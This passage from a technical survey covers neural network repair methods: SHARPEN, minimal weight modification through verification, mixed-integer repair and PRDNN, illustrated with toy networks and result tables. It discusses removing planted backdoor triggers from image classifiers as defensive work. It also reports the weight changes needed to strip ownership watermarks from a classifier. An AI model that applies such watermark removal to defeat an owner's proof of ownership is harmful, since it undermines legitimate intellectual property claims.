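In the toy network at (0.9, 0.9), suppose the two neurons are the players and the winnings are the excess of y over 2. Neither neuron exceeds the limit alone, so whichever joins first adds nothing and the other adds the full 0.6. Averaged over the two orders, each neuron gets 0.3. If the winnings are the output y itself, the neurons get 1.7 and 0.9. The ranking depends on the choice of winnings, and equal blame for a violation does not mean both weights are equally easy to repair.

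Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*, apply the idea to full-sized image classifiers with a tool called SHARPEN. Exact Shapley values are NP-hard to compute, so SHARPEN uses an approximation, Deep SHAP, which needs only one backward pass through the network. The main test is backdoor removal. A backdoor is a hidden trigger, such as a small patch of pixels, that an attacker plants during training so that any image containing it gets the attacker's chosen class. SHARPEN works in three steps:

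1. It computes the neurons' Shapley values on a triggered image in both the faulty network and a clean one, and selects the layers where they differ most.
2. Within those layers, it selects the neurons with the largest differences.
3. It adjusts their weights with CMA-ES, a search method that needs no gradients. CMA-ES draws random changes from a bell-shaped distribution, ranks them, and shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the better ones. In this way it learns which weights should change together.

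Sun and colleagues planted three kinds of trigger in each of three networks: VGG13 on CIFAR10, ResNet18 on traffic signs and VGG16 on ten classes of ImageNet photographs. They compared SHARPEN with several tools, including AI-Lancet and I-REPAIR. AI-Lancet compares features to find faulty neurons and flips the signs of their values. I-REPAIR finds influential neurons and corrects them by gradient descent. In each cell below, the first number is the reduction in the attack's success rate and the second is the change in accuracy, both as percentages of the original value, averaged over the three triggers.

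| Tool | VGG13 | ResNet18 | VGG16 | Mean total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARE | 98 / −6 | 94 / −4 | 1 / −2 | 13,655 s |
| AI-Lancet | 97 / −51 | 34 / −5 | 98 / −72 | 2,535 s |
| I-REPAIR | 98 / −17 | 99 / −10 | 91 / −44 | 517 s |
| SHARPEN | 99 / −1 | 100 / +5 | 92 / −5 | 80 s |

SHARPEN gives the best balance here, although removing one of the triggers lowered VGG16's accuracy by 11%. CARE ran for eleven hours on VGG16 and had almost no effect on the backdoor.

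A serious weakness of the backdoor experiments is that Sun and colleagues use the network from before the attack as the clean network for comparison. An owner who still had that network could go back to it. SHARPEN also reduced the success of adversarial examples by 95% on VGG13 and 99.8% on ResNet18, but the test examples came from the same collection as the repair examples, all generated by FGSM against the original network. An attacker would generate new ones against the repaired network.

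### Does a fault sit in a few weights?

If localization works, changing randomly chosen weights should work much less well than changing the localized ones. When Sohn and colleagues changed random weights with Arachne, they repaired nothing on any of the three classifiers. This was a weak test, because they changed only one weight per faulty image, out of about 41,000 in the last layer of the CIFAR10 network. However, changing a single weight chosen by its gradient corrected the image in 23% of runs on CIFAR10 and 33% on traffic signs, so the gradient carries useful information.

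In a stronger test, Sun and colleagues ran the same search on equal numbers of neurons chosen from the top of the ranking, from the bottom or at random. The table shows how much each choice reduced the fault.

| Fault | Top-ranked | Random | Bottom-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor, VGG13 | 99% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| Adversarial examples, VGG13 | 95% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| Unfairness by race, income prediction | 91% | 36% | 17% |

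Location clearly matters for the first two faults. The unfairness seems more widely spread, or at least many neurons can compensate for it. A backdoor is also a favourable case for localization because the attacker adds it to a network that already works, whereas faults that arise in ordinary training may be less concentrated.

Even the strong results do not show that the fault is confined to the top-ranked neurons. Another small set might work equally well, as either neuron does in the toy network. The neurons that can correct a fault may also be needed for other tasks. Dong and colleagues found this with nRepair, which normally applies each repair only in the small input region where the network failed. When they applied the repairs to all inputs, their smallest digit classifier kept 98.7% of its original accuracy, but the largest kept only 65.5%. Repairs also involved more neurons in the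 largest network, about 14 on average compared with 3 in the smallest.

### Combining localization with a proof

Ma and colleagues say that NNrepair, Arachne, CARE, I-REPAIR, VeRe and AI-Lancet give no guarantee and cannot repair a region specification. All except AI-Lancet also need extra clean data. The repaired network may still break the property, sometimes even on the inputs the repair was meant to correct. Ma and colleagues tested I-REPAIR in 24 backdoor settings, giving it 50 triggered images and 1% of the clean training data in each. It corrected all 50 images in only one setting and none in five.

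These results look much worse than those of Sun and colleagues, partly because the criteria differ. Sun and colleagues count an attack as defeated if the network no longer outputs the attacker's chosen class, even if its new answer is also wrong, whereas Ma and colleagues require the correct class.

Localization can still be useful if a verifier checks the result. nRepair computes the gradient of the violation with respect to every neuron's output and picks the neuron with the largest gradient. It shifts that neuron's output against the gradient and calls the verifier, repeating this until the verifier proves the property or the program reaches a limit. Dong and colleagues repaired 98.46% of the faulty ACAS Xu regions this way, changing about 3 of the 300 neurons in each. A poor choice of neuron can waste time but cannot lead the program to accept a faulty network. Verification took 99.98%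 of the running time on ACAS Xu, so choosing neurons better could save a lot of time if it led to fewer verifier calls.

An exact solver could also use the scores to choose which weights to treat as variables. At the toy network's worst corner, (1, 1), the gradient is 2 for a and 1 for b. Changing only a gives the l1 repair found earlier, a = 0.5. Changing only b also gives a provable repair, but b must fall to 0, which doubles the total change and removes the second neuron from the output.

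Letting the solver change too few weights can make a repair impossible. If y could be at most 1.5, changing a alone would fail because y would still be 2 at the corner (1, 0). Changing b alone would fail because y would be at least 2 at (1, 1), unless b became negative and pushed y below 0 elsewhere. Setting both to 0.5 would satisfy every constraint. When a solver finds no repair by changing only the top-scoring weights, the next step is to let it change more weights.

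## 2020: the smallest change of weights, and how hard it is to find

The more weights a solver may change, the longer its search takes. *Automated Repair of Neural Networks* (2022) describes a search that tries single weights first and then larger sets, using a solver to check whether changing each set could meet the specification. A network with n weights has 2ⁿ − 1 such sets, so the search skips any set containing a smaller set that has already failed. This can rule out the only repair. In the toy network with the limit lowered to 1.5, changing a or b alone is not enough, so the search would never try changing both.

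*Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification* (Goldberger, Adi and colleagues, 2020) instead lets all the weights in one layer change and looks for the smallest change that repairs the network.

### The minimal modification problem

The modification problem is to change the weights of a network N so that its outputs on a finite list of inputs meet a given requirement. The new network N′ must have the same neurons and connections as N and be within a distance δ of it, measured weight by weight. In Goldberger and colleagues' example, eight weights change by −0.5, 1, 1, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, so the l1 distance is 4 and the l-infinity distance is 1.

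The minimal modification problem is to find the closest such network. If a solver can solve the first problem for any given δ, a binary search over δ solves the second. Suppose a repair exists within distance 1. The search tries 0.5 next, then 0.25 if it succeeds or 0.75 if it fails. Ten steps narrow the range about a thousandfold. The result is minimal up to a small tolerance, provided the solver finds a repair whenever one exists.

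### From repair to verification

Goldberger and colleagues explain the method on a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂),  h₂ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂),  y₁ = h₁ − h₂,  y₂ = h₂ − h₁.

At the input (3, 4), the hidden neurons output 0 and 2, so the scores are (−2, 2) and the network assigns the second label. The repair must make y₁ at least as large as y₂.

Suppose first that all eight weights may change, by unknown amounts w₁ to w₈. Then

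y₁ = (1 + w₅) · ReLU(3w₁ + 4w₃ − 5) + (−1 + w₇) · ReLU(3w₂ + 4w₄ + 2).

Each ReLU contains unknowns, and another unknown multiplies its output. In a deeper network, still more unknowns would multiply these products inside further ReLUs. Standard solvers for linear constraints cannot handle such expressions.

If only the hidden layer may change, w₅ to w₈ are zero and the products disappear:

y₁ = ReLU(3w₁ + 4w₃ − 5) − ReLU(3w₂ + 4w₄ + 2),  y₂ = −y₁.

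This is an ordinary ReLU network whose inputs are the weight changes w₁ to w₄. The original input values, 3 and 4, are now weights. A verifier can therefore check whether y₁ can reach y₂ while every wᵢ stays between −δ and δ. Any "counterexample" it returns is a repair. If it proves none exists, no change to this layer within δ can repair the network.

This example is small enough to solve by hand. Under the l-infinity norm, the smallest change is w₂ = w₄ = −2/7, which turns the second neuron off and ties the two scores at 0. For the first label to win outright, the first neuron must turn on, which takes changes of more than 5/7. *Efficient Adversarial Input Generation via Neural Net Patching* (2022) uses the same example. It narrows the search by working backwards from the outputs to find which weights should rise and which should fall. In the hidden layer, w₁ and w₃ only need to rise, and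 w₂ and w₄ only need to fall.

If only the output layer may change, the hidden values stay at 0 and 2. The scores are then y₁ = 2(−1 + w₇) and y₂ = 2(1 + w₈). No ReLU contains an unknown, so finding the smallest change is a linear program, whose solution is w₇ = 1 and w₈ = −1. This is easier to solve than the hidden-layer problem, but the change is 3.5 times as large.

Goldberger and colleagues used a linear program only for the l-infinity norm, because the l1 norm contains absolute values. But Sotoudeh and Thakur note that a linear program can also minimise the l1 norm if it has extra variables. For each weight change w, the program includes a variable t with t ≥ w and t ≥ −w, and it minimises the sum of the t's.

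The verifier needs a copy of the new network for each input, and all the copies share the same weight changes. Each additional input adds another copy of every ReLU from the repaired layer onwards. In an ACAS Xu network, that means 300 more ReLUs if the repair changes the first hidden layer, 50 if it changes the last hidden layer and none if it changes the output layer.

### How hard is the problem?

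Verification is NP-complete even when the conditions on inputs and outputs are simple lists of linear constraints. The reduction above shows that repairing one layer for fixed inputs is no harder than verification, but it doesn't show that it is equally hard.

A network that Wurm constructs for other proofs makes it easy to show that the smallest change is hard to find. It encodes a logical formula with n variables and m clauses, each of which joins three variables or their negations with "or". Given a 0 or 1 for each variable, the network outputs the number of true clauses. Rounding other inputs to 0 or 1 never lowers the output, and the output is 0 when every input is 1/2.

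We now add a layer in front that multiplies the constant 1 by n weights, all equal to 1/2. The network outputs 0, but suppose the specification requires m. A repair of the new layer exists exactly when some choice of true and false satisfies the whole formula. Deciding this is a standard NP-complete problem, so repairing a hidden layer is NP-hard even for a single input. Sotoudeh and Thakur also describe single-layer repair as NP-hard. Their decoupled network avoids the difficulty because changing its output weights cannot turn neurons on or off.

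When several layers may change, the relevant complexity class is ∃ℝ, which covers problems that reduce to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. It contains NP, and most researchers believe it is larger. The exact results here concern the training problem of deciding whether a network of a given shape has weights that bring its total error on a given data set below a threshold.

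- *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* (2021) proves the result in its title for two-layer networks with arbitrary connections. As *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024) records, the proof uses neurons that pass their input on unchanged, so the difficulty does not depend on ReLUs.
- *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete* (2022) extends this to ordinary two-layer ReLU networks, even with only two inputs and two outputs.
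- Zhang had already proved ∃ℝ-completeness in 1992 for the case in which some of the weights are given. This is the closest to repair, where most weights stay fixed.

The difficulty of training also depends on the number of neurons. Training a two-layer ReLU network is NP-hard even for two-dimensional data, according to *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension* (2023). But *The Computational Complexity of ReLU Network Training Parameterized by Data Dimensionality* (2021) gives algorithms for a range of loss functions that run in polynomial time when both the dimension and the number of neurons are fixed, though the exponent grows with the dimension.

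Training to zero error is a kind of pointwise repair in which all weights may change by any amount and the specification fixes the exact outputs. The training results therefore suggest that repairing all layers at once is very hard in the worst case, but they do not cover finding the smallest change or starting from a network that is already nearly right.

Limiting the size of the changes may not make the problem much easier. Wurm considers networks without ReLUs, which are easy to verify when their weights are known. If each weight may vary within a tiny range, deciding whether some choice of weights within those ranges produces a forbidden output becomes ∃ℝ-complete.

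### Removing watermarks

Goldberger and colleagues first tested their method on watermarks. A company that sells a network can train it to give unexpected labels to a few secret inputs, and later use those inputs to prove ownership. Removing a watermark is a modification problem in which the goal is to find the smallest change to the weights that alters the label of a secret input.

They trained a digit classifier with 150 hidden neurons and 100 watermarks, and changed only the 1,500 weights of its output layer. The table shows the average size of the smallest change they found. They stopped at five watermarks under the l1 norm because the solver became too slow.

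| Watermarks removed | l-infinity change | l1 change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 27.95 |
| 5 | 0.79 | 118.09 |
| 25 | 1.86 | not tested |
| 100 | 2.18 | not tested |

To remove one watermark, the l-infinity repair changed almost every weight by about 0.32, while the l1 repair changed a single weight by about 35. Removing all 100 watermarks under the l-infinity norm also destroyed most of the network's accuracy. The watermarks were not independent, since removing five chosen ones in one l1 experiment removed 80 in total.

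The lower limit is the useful result for the owner. No watermark disappeared unless some output weight changed by at least 0.30. The experiment did not test changes to the hidden layer, so smaller changes there might still remove the watermarks. In the example with two hidden neurons, the hidden layer needed a much smaller change than the output layer did.

### ACAS Xu: three repairs in several days

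The second test used the ACAS Xu network that violates property 8. Property 8 is a region specification, so Goldberger and colleagues ran their method inside the counterexample loop, computing the smallest l1 change to the output layer in each round.

The first two repairs each changed one weight and the third changed two, by roughly 0.002 to 0.003. The experimenters stopped the verifier after it had spent several days checking the third repaired network without finishing. They had corrected the known counterexamples but did not know whether others remained. The counterexamples were far apart, which suggested that the fault was not confined to one small area.

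Sotoudeh and Thakur later wrote that Goldberger and colleagues' method could repair only three points after a few days, whereas their own repaired infinitely many in under thirty seconds on the same network. The speed difference is real, but the tasks were different. Goldberger and colleagues tried to prove the property on the whole five-dimensional box, and their run ended during verification, not during the search for new weights. Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired ten two-dimensional slices of the box and did not prove the property on the rest.

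### Changing several layers

*Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks* (Refaeli and Katz, 2021) extended the method to several layers with a tool called 3M-DNN. The tool cuts the network in two at a hidden layer and chooses new values for the neurons there. It then looks for a single-layer repair that makes the first part produce these values, and another that makes the second part turn them into a correct output. 3M-DNN repeats this with different values until time runs out and returns the smallest total change it found. More cuts allow more layers to change.

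In a small example, the scores are 11 and −11, and the repair must make the second exceed the first by at least 0.1, which rules out ties. The best single-layer repair lowers an output weight from 1 to −1.21, a change of 2.21. With two layers, 3M-DNN can change an early weight from 0.01 to 0, an effect that later layers multiply by 1,000. It also raises an output weight from −1 to 1.1, for a total change of 2.11.

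But raising the early weight to 0.046 and lowering the other output weight from 1 to −1.046 also works, with a smaller total change of about 2.08. 3M-DNN can miss such repairs because infinitely many values are possible at the cut, and it tries only some of the values on a grid. Every repair it returns is correct on the listed inputs but isn't guaranteed to be the smallest.

Refaeli and Katz tested the tool on a digit classifier with six hidden layers of 20 neurons. They ran 2,000 repairs of one misclassified image and 2,000 of two, allowing up to 1,000 seconds for each repair. Changing two layers instead of one barely reduced the average l-infinity change, from 0.0307 to 0.0305 for one image and from 0.0464 to 0.0459 for two. The single-layer method usually finished within a minute.

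The search starts with no change at the cut, which amounts to repairing the last layer alone, then takes small steps to look for a better repair. These results suggest that it rarely improves much on its starting point. In the only three-layer test, the best repair after an hour had a change of 0.251, larger than any of the 2,000 single-layer repairs of one image. Allowing more layers to change cannot make the true minimum larger, so the change it found was probably well above the minimum.

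### Mixed-integer repair

A small change in the weights can still alter a network's behaviour widely. In *Local Repair of Neural Networks Using Optimization*, Majd, Zhou and colleagues (2021) therefore minimise the training loss together with the largest weight change. They change one layer and require the network to meet the specification on a set of sampled inputs.

The loss is a sum of squares, so the problem becomes a mixed-integer quadratic program. Let z be the input to a ReLU, with known limits L < 0 and U > 0, let h be its output, and let φ be its on/off variable. The constraints are:

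h ≥ 0,  h ≥ z,  h ≤ Uφ,  h ≤ z − L(1 − φ).

If φ = 1, these constraints give h = z, and if φ = 0, they give h = 0. As in the reduction to verification, every sample needs its own copy of each ReLU from the repaired layer onwards. Repairing a last hidden layer of 32 neurons with 150 samples therefore takes 4,800 binary variables φ. With 256 neurons and 1,000 samples, it takes 256,000. Repairing the output layer takes none, which leaves an ordinary quadratic program.

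Majd and colleagues tried the method on four tasks. Where the table gives several values, they are in the same order as the layers or groups listed.

| Task | Hidden layers | Layer changed | Largest weight change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate points but keep them inside a given area | 2 of 3 neurons | first, second, output | 0.39, 0.44, 0.76 |
| Predict the position of a robot arm's tip, within a limit | 3 of 20 neurons | third, output | 0.58, 0.80 |
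| ACAS Xu, two groups of faulty inputs | 6 of 50 neurons | output | 0.0001, 0.0011 |
| Steer a robot around an obstacle | 2 of 10 neurons | output | 2.45 |

In the first two tasks, repairing a hidden layer took smaller weight changes and gave more accurate predictions than repairing the output layer. The ACAS Xu repairs corrected the sampled faults, but this does not prove that property 8 holds on the whole box.

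Majd, Clark and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair*, applied the method to a powered lower-leg prosthesis. The network had three hidden layers of 32 neurons and predicted the ankle angle from motion sensors. They used 150 samples to impose three kinds of safety limit:

| Requirement | Average repair time | Faulty test inputs corrected |
|---|---|---|
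| Limit the ankle angle | 233 s | 99% |
| Limit how fast the angle changes | 112 s | 98% |
| Avoid certain combinations of joint angles | 480 s | 93% |

For the second and third requirements, no change to the output layer could satisfy the constraints on the samples, so a hidden layer had to change. The guarantee covers only the 150 samples, so the corrections to the test inputs were measured, not proved. To cover a whole region, Majd and colleagues propose running the method inside a counterexample loop, which may not end.

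Larger networks took much longer. With 256 neurons per layer and 1,000 samples, the solver found a repair that corrected every faulty sample, but it had not proved the repair optimal when the experimenters stopped it after ten hours.

Changing only part of a layer was much faster. With 64 neurons per layer, a full repair took six hours and reached an objective value (the value the program minimises) of 40.29. Changing only ten neurons took 30 minutes and reached 42.99, but some other choices of ten neurons allowed no repair.

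## 2021: repairing one layer by linear programming

Mixed-integer repair of a hidden layer needs many on/off variables. Sotoudeh and Thakur avoided these variables by repairing a slightly different kind of network, in which a weight change cannot switch any neuron on or off. Their tool, PRDNN, can therefore repair any single layer by solving a linear program. It handles pointwise specifications and, in one or two dimensions, region specifications.

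### Two effects of one weight

A network with one input x and three hidden neurons shows the obstacle. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *SyReNN*, use it as an example:

h₁ = ReLU(−x),  h₂ = ReLU(x),  h₃ = ReLU(x − 1),  y = h₃ − h₂ − h₁.

Between x = −1 and x = 2 it has three linear regions.

| Region | Neurons on | Output y |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | h₁ | x |
| 0 to 1 | h₂ | −x |
| 1 to 2 | h₂ and h₃ | −1 |

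Suppose the weight from x to h₃ rises from 1 to 2, so that h₃ = ReLU(2x − 1). In the right-hand region the output changes from −1 to x − 1. The region also grows, because h₃ now becomes positive above x = 0.5 instead of above x = 1.

Because of this coupling, the output at a fixed input is piecewise linear in the weight. At x = 0.75, the output is −0.75 for weights below 4/3, then rises by 0.75 per unit of weight. A deep network has many such bends for every input, and a solver must determine which side of each bend the repair lies on.

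### The decoupled network

A decoupled network has two weight matrices for each layer. The matrices A₁, A₂, … form the activation channel, which decides which neurons are on. The matrices V₁, V₂, … form the value channel, which computes the output. Both channels start from the same input, a₀ = v₀ = x, and each hidden layer i computes

aᵢ = ReLU(Aᵢaᵢ₋₁),  vᵢ = DᵢVᵢvᵢ₋₁.

Here Dᵢ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron that is on in the activation channel and a 0 for each neuron that is off. A neuron in the value channel therefore passes its input through, even if it is negative, when its partner in the activation channel is on, and outputs 0 otherwise. The last layer has no ReLU, and the network's output is y = Vₙvₙ₋₁. Biases count as weights on an extra input that is always 1.

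Any ordinary ReLU network has an equivalent decoupled network, in which both channels use the original weights. To prove this, suppose the two channels hold the same values before some layer, as they do at the input. Each value neuron then receives the same number z as its partner, and both output z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The channels therefore hold the same values after the layer and, by induction, at the output.

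The property that makes repair easy is that the output is linear in the weights of any one value layer. Fix the input x and let only Vⱼ change. The full calculation is

y = Vₙ Dₙ₋₁ Vₙ₋₁ … Dⱼ Vⱼ vⱼ₋₁.

Each D depends only on x and the activation weights, so it stays constant. The vector vⱼ₋₁ is also constant because it comes from earlier layers. If L is the product of everything to the left of Vⱼ, then y = L Vⱼ vⱼ₋₁. This expression contains each unknown weight once, multiplied only by constants. If two value layers changed at once, their unknown weights would multiply each other, and the problem would no longer be linear.

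The construction also covers smooth activation functions such as tanh. Each value neuron then applies the function's tangent line at the input its partner activation neuron received. For example, if the activation neuron receives −1, it outputs tanh(−1) ≈ −0.76, and the value neuron uses the line through that point with slope 0.42. If the value neuron receives −0.5, it outputs about −0.55, whereas tanh(−0.5) is about −0.46. Both proofs still work because the tangent is affine and equals the function at the point where it touches the curve.

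*A Symbolic Neural Network Representation and its Application* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) contains an earlier version of the idea, using "masking networks" that separate the activation pattern from the output. That method changed one weight at a time and tried to satisfy as many constraints as possible. The 2021 method changes a whole layer at once and either satisfies all the constraints or proves that it cannot.

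### Repairing finitely many inputs

Let Δ be the list of changes to the weights of the chosen value layer. The repaired output is

N′(x) = N(x) + JₓΔ.

The Jacobian Jₓ is the table of derivatives of the outputs with respect to these weights. For a weight from neuron q to neuron p, the derivative is the value of q multiplied by the entry of L that gives the effect of p on the output. In a decoupled network this formula is exact for changes of any size to these weights, whereas in an ordinary ReLU network it holds only until some neuron switches on or off.

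A specification that requires A·N(x) ≤ b therefore becomes

A·JₓΔ ≤ b − A·N(x),

which is a list of linear inequalities in Δ. To make a classifier choose a particular class, for instance, the list has one inequality for each rival class. Every input in the specification adds its own inequalities on the same Δ, and a linear program finds the smallest Δ under the l1 or l-infinity norm. If the inequalities contradict each other, the solver proves that too. The running time is polynomial in the size of the specification and the number of weights in the layer.

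In the example network, N(0.5) = −0.5 and N(1.5) = −1. Suppose the specification requires an output between −1 and −0.8 at x = 0.5, and between −0.2 and 0 at x = 1.5. Let Δ₂ and Δ₃ be the changes to the weights from x to h₂ and h₃, and Δ₄ the change to the bias of h₃. The neuron h₁ is off at both inputs, so changing its weight has no effect. The outputs become

N′(0.5) = −0.5 − 0.5Δ₂,
N′(1.5) = −1 − 1.5Δ₂ + 1.5Δ₃ + Δ₄.

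The requirement at 0.5 restricts Δ₂ to between 0.6 and 1. Raising Δ₂ lowers the output at 1.5, which is already too low, so the best choice is Δ₂ = 0.6. The requirement at 1.5 then becomes 1.5Δ₃ + Δ₄ ≥ 1.7, plus an upper limit. Because Δ₃ has the larger coefficient, the smallest l1 repair is Δ₂ = 0.6, Δ₃ ≈ 1.133 and Δ₄ = 0, which makes the outputs exactly −0.8 and −0.2. Under the l-infinity norm, the smallest repair sets Δ₃ = Δ₄ = 0.68.

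The same l1 changes would not repair the ordinary network. Its third neuron would become ReLU(2.133x − 1), which turns on at x ≈ 0.47 instead of x = 1. The neuron would then be on at x = 0.5, where the output would be about −0.73, outside the allowed range. In the decoupled network, the activation channel keeps its old weights, so h₃ stays off at x = 0.5.

### From points to regions

Changing the value weights does not move the borders of the linear regions, since only the activation channel determines them, so the repaired network is still affine within each region. Every point of a bounded region with flat sides is a weighted average of the region's vertices, and the network's output at that point is the same weighted average of its outputs at the vertices. If the outputs at all the vertices satisfy a set of linear inequalities, the outputs throughout the region do too.

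Region repair therefore reduces to pointwise repair. PRDNN splits the specified region along the borders of the network's linear regions, then uses a linear program to repair the vertices of the resulting pieces, called "key points". A single-layer repair exists for the infinitely many inputs in the specified region if and only if one exists for the key points. The reduction requires a piecewise-linear activation function such as ReLU, because a tanh network has no linear regions.

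Suppose the example network must keep its output between −0.8 and −0.4 for every x from 0.5 to 1.5. The original output falls from −0.5 to −1 as x rises to 1 and then stays at −1, so every input above 0.8 is a counterexample. The border at x = 1 cuts the interval into two pieces with four endpoints in total:

| Key point | Repaired output |
|---|---|
| x = 0.5 | −0.5 − 0.5Δ₂ |
| x = 1, left piece | −1 − Δ₂ |
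| x = 1, right piece | −1 − Δ₂ + Δ₃ + Δ₄ |
| x = 1.5 | −1 − 1.5Δ₂ + 1.5Δ₃ + Δ₄ |

The point x = 1 appears twice because h₃ is off in the left piece and on in the right piece, and a repair can affect the two pieces differently. At x = 0.5, the output is at most −0.4 only if Δ₂ is at least −0.2. On the left side of x = 1, it is at least −0.8 only if Δ₂ is at most −0.2. That leaves Δ₂ = −0.2 as the only possibility. With no other change, the outputs at the key points are −0.4, −0.8, −0.8 and −0.7, so this single change repairs the whole interval. (The published constraints omit Δ₃ + Δ₄ from the third line, but the solution is the same.)

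### Finding the linear regions

PRDNN uses SyReNN, a separate program by Sotoudeh and Thakur, to list the linear regions. SyReNN starts with a polygon in a two-dimensional slice of the input space and works through the network one layer at a time. At each layer, it checks whether any neuron's input is positive at one corner of a piece of the polygon and negative at another. If so, the neuron switches along the line where its input is zero, and SyReNN cuts the piece in two along that line.

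The cut is easy to locate because the neuron's input is affine within the piece. If that input is −1 at one corner and 3 at the next, it reaches zero a quarter of the way along the edge between them. In a plane, the program can store the corners in order around the boundary, and a cutting line crosses the boundary at just two points. Higher-dimensional shapes need more complicated descriptions and usually far more pieces.

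The number of pieces can grow exponentially in the worst case. Sotoudeh and Thakur cite theoretical work that suggests growth is more typically mⁿ for a network with m neurons and a region with n dimensions. An ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons, so mⁿ is 90,000 in two dimensions and about 2.4 trillion in five.

### Misclassified photographs

Sotoudeh and Thakur first tested pointwise repair on a version of SqueezeNet with nine classes and 727,626 weights. It classified 93.6% of ordinary photographs correctly but only 18.6% of the 752 difficult ones. They ran PRDNN to correct 100, 200, 400 and then all 752 difficult photographs, repairing each of ten layers in turn. For comparison, they fine-tuned all the layers together, with training batches of 2 or 16 images, until every chosen photograph was classified correctly.

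The table shows the drawdown in percentage points, followed by the time taken. PRDNN's figures are for whichever layer had the lowest drawdown.

| Photographs | PRDNN, best layer | Fine-tuning, batches of 2 | Fine-tuning, batches of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.6 in 1 min 39 s | 10.2 in 4 min 32 s | 8.2 in 9 min 24 s |
| 200 | 1.1 in 2 min 51 s | 9.6 in 12 min 20 s | 9.6 in 26 min 35 s |
| 400 | 5.1 in 4 min 45 s | 13.8 in 34 min | 11.1 in 1 h 9 min |
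| 752 | 5.3 in 8 min 28 s | 15.4 in 1 h 22 min | 13.4 in 2 h 33 min |

PRDNN lost much less accuracy in every case, but the comparison of times unfairly favors it, because nobody knows in advance which layer is best to repair. Repairing the worst layer lowered accuracy by as much as 58.8 points. Repairing all ten layers for the 752 photographs took 4 hours 10 minutes one after another, longer than fine-tuning, or 1 hour 26 minutes in parallel. The experimenters also chose the best layer using the same 500 or so ordinary photographs on which they report its drawdown, so the result looks slightly better than it would on new photographs.

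With up to 400 photographs, PRDNN found a repair in every layer. With all 752, it found repairs in seven layers, proved that two others had none, and ran out of time on the remaining one. The difficult photographs have no feature in common, so the experiment did not measure generalization.

### Digits in fog

The second experiment tested region repair on the lines from clean digits to foggy ones. The small classifier had 96.5% accuracy on clean digits and about 20% on foggy ones. SyReNN took about a second to cut 100 lines into pieces, with 16,024 key points in total.

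Fine-tuning used an equal number of random points from the lines. The table shows drawdown on 10,000 clean digits, then generalization to 10,000 foggy test digits, both in percentage points.

| Lines | PRDNN, second layer | PRDNN, last layer | Fine-tuning, rate 0.01 | Fine-tuning, rate 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3 / 30.7 | 5.7 / 32.1 | 8.3 / 27.5 | 56.0 / 4.2 |
| 25 | 1.8 / 35.5 | 5.5 / 38.3 | 3.8 / 51.0 | 36.5 / 22.4 |
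| 50 | 2.6 / 38.3 | 5.9 / 44.5 | 4.7 / 55.8 | 85.2 / −8.2 |
| 100 | 2.4 / 42.9 | 5.9 / 46.0 | 3.2 / 60.0 | 31.4 / 37.7 |

Sotoudeh and Thakur write that fine-tuning sometimes generalized slightly better, but with higher drawdown. With the lower learning rate and 100 lines, however, its generalization was 14 points higher than PRDNN's better result, and its drawdown was less than 1 point higher than the second-layer repair's. Fine-tuning also took less than two seconds, while PRDNN took 18 seconds for the last layer and 11 minutes for the second, which has about ten times as many weights.

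PRDNN's advantages here were that it has no learning rate to set and that its guarantee covers every fog density on the chosen lines.

### Slices of an ACAS Xu property

The third experiment concerned property 8 of ACAS Xu, which requires the network to advise either clear of conflict or weak left throughout a five-dimensional box. PRDNN could not handle this specification directly. SyReNN cannot list the linear regions of a five-dimensional box, so Sotoudeh and Thakur used ten random two-dimensional slices that contained violations. A linear program requires all its constraints to hold at once, so it cannot express a choice between two advisories. At each key point they therefore required whichever of the two the original network ranked higher.

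A network satisfies the property at a point if it gives either of the two advisories there, but extending this to the whole piece requires the same choice at all its corners. Suppose the network issues the advisory with the lowest score, and the scores for clear of conflict, weak left and strong left are 0, 10 and 1 at one corner and 10, 0 and 1 at another. The network gives an allowed advisory at both corners, but halfway between them the scores are 5, 5 and 1, so it advises strong left. Sotoudeh and Thakur describe the choice as made separately for each key point and do not discuss this case.

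PRDNN found a repair in the last layer in 21 seconds and proved that no repair exists in any other single layer. The linear program itself, which covered more than 150,000 key points, took 7 seconds. The table compares the repair with fine-tuning on the two sets of 5,466 inputs outside the specification.

| Method | Counterexamples left | Correct inputs broken |
|---|---|---|
| PRDNN | 290 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning | 216 | 650 |

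The repair generalized well, but the 290 remaining counterexamples show that the network still violates property 8.

Fine-tuning used a poor sample, since only 3 of its random points were counterexamples. A version that changed only one layer and stopped early did well outside the sample. When applied to either of the last two layers, it corrected all 5,466 counterexamples and broke less than 1% of the correct inputs. But it left between 10 and 50 errors on the sampled points, depending on the layer, which was more than before fine-tuning.

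### What PRDNN cannot repair

PRDNN finds the smallest change to one chosen layer of a decoupled network. A smaller change to a different layer, or to several layers together, might also work. When PRDNN reports that no repair exists, it has ruled out only changes to the chosen layer.

A decoupled network cannot meet some specifications, whichever layer changes, because the borders of its linear regions cannot move. *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with the inputs 2.5, 3 and 3.5, which all lie in one linear region. The output must be at most 0.4 at 2.5, at least 0.5 at 3, and at most 0.5 at 3.5. An affine function's value at 3 is the average of its values at 2.5 and 3.5, which here is at most 0.45, so the specification cannot be met while all three inputs are in one region. An ordinary network can meet it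 by moving a border between the inputs, and the paper's method, which can change several layers, finds such a repair.

The restriction to two dimensions comes from listing the regions, not from the linear program. Fu and Li ran PRDNN on HCAS, a simplified version of ACAS Xu with three inputs and 125 hidden neurons. They used one tool to find 87 faulty linear regions and another to find their vertices. Finding the vertices took 25 seconds, and solving the linear program took less than one. Repairing the first layer corrected all 87 regions but lowered the network's accuracy on its training data from 97.9% to 85.6%. Repairing the last layer instead lowered it to 70.5%.

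### The cost of two channels

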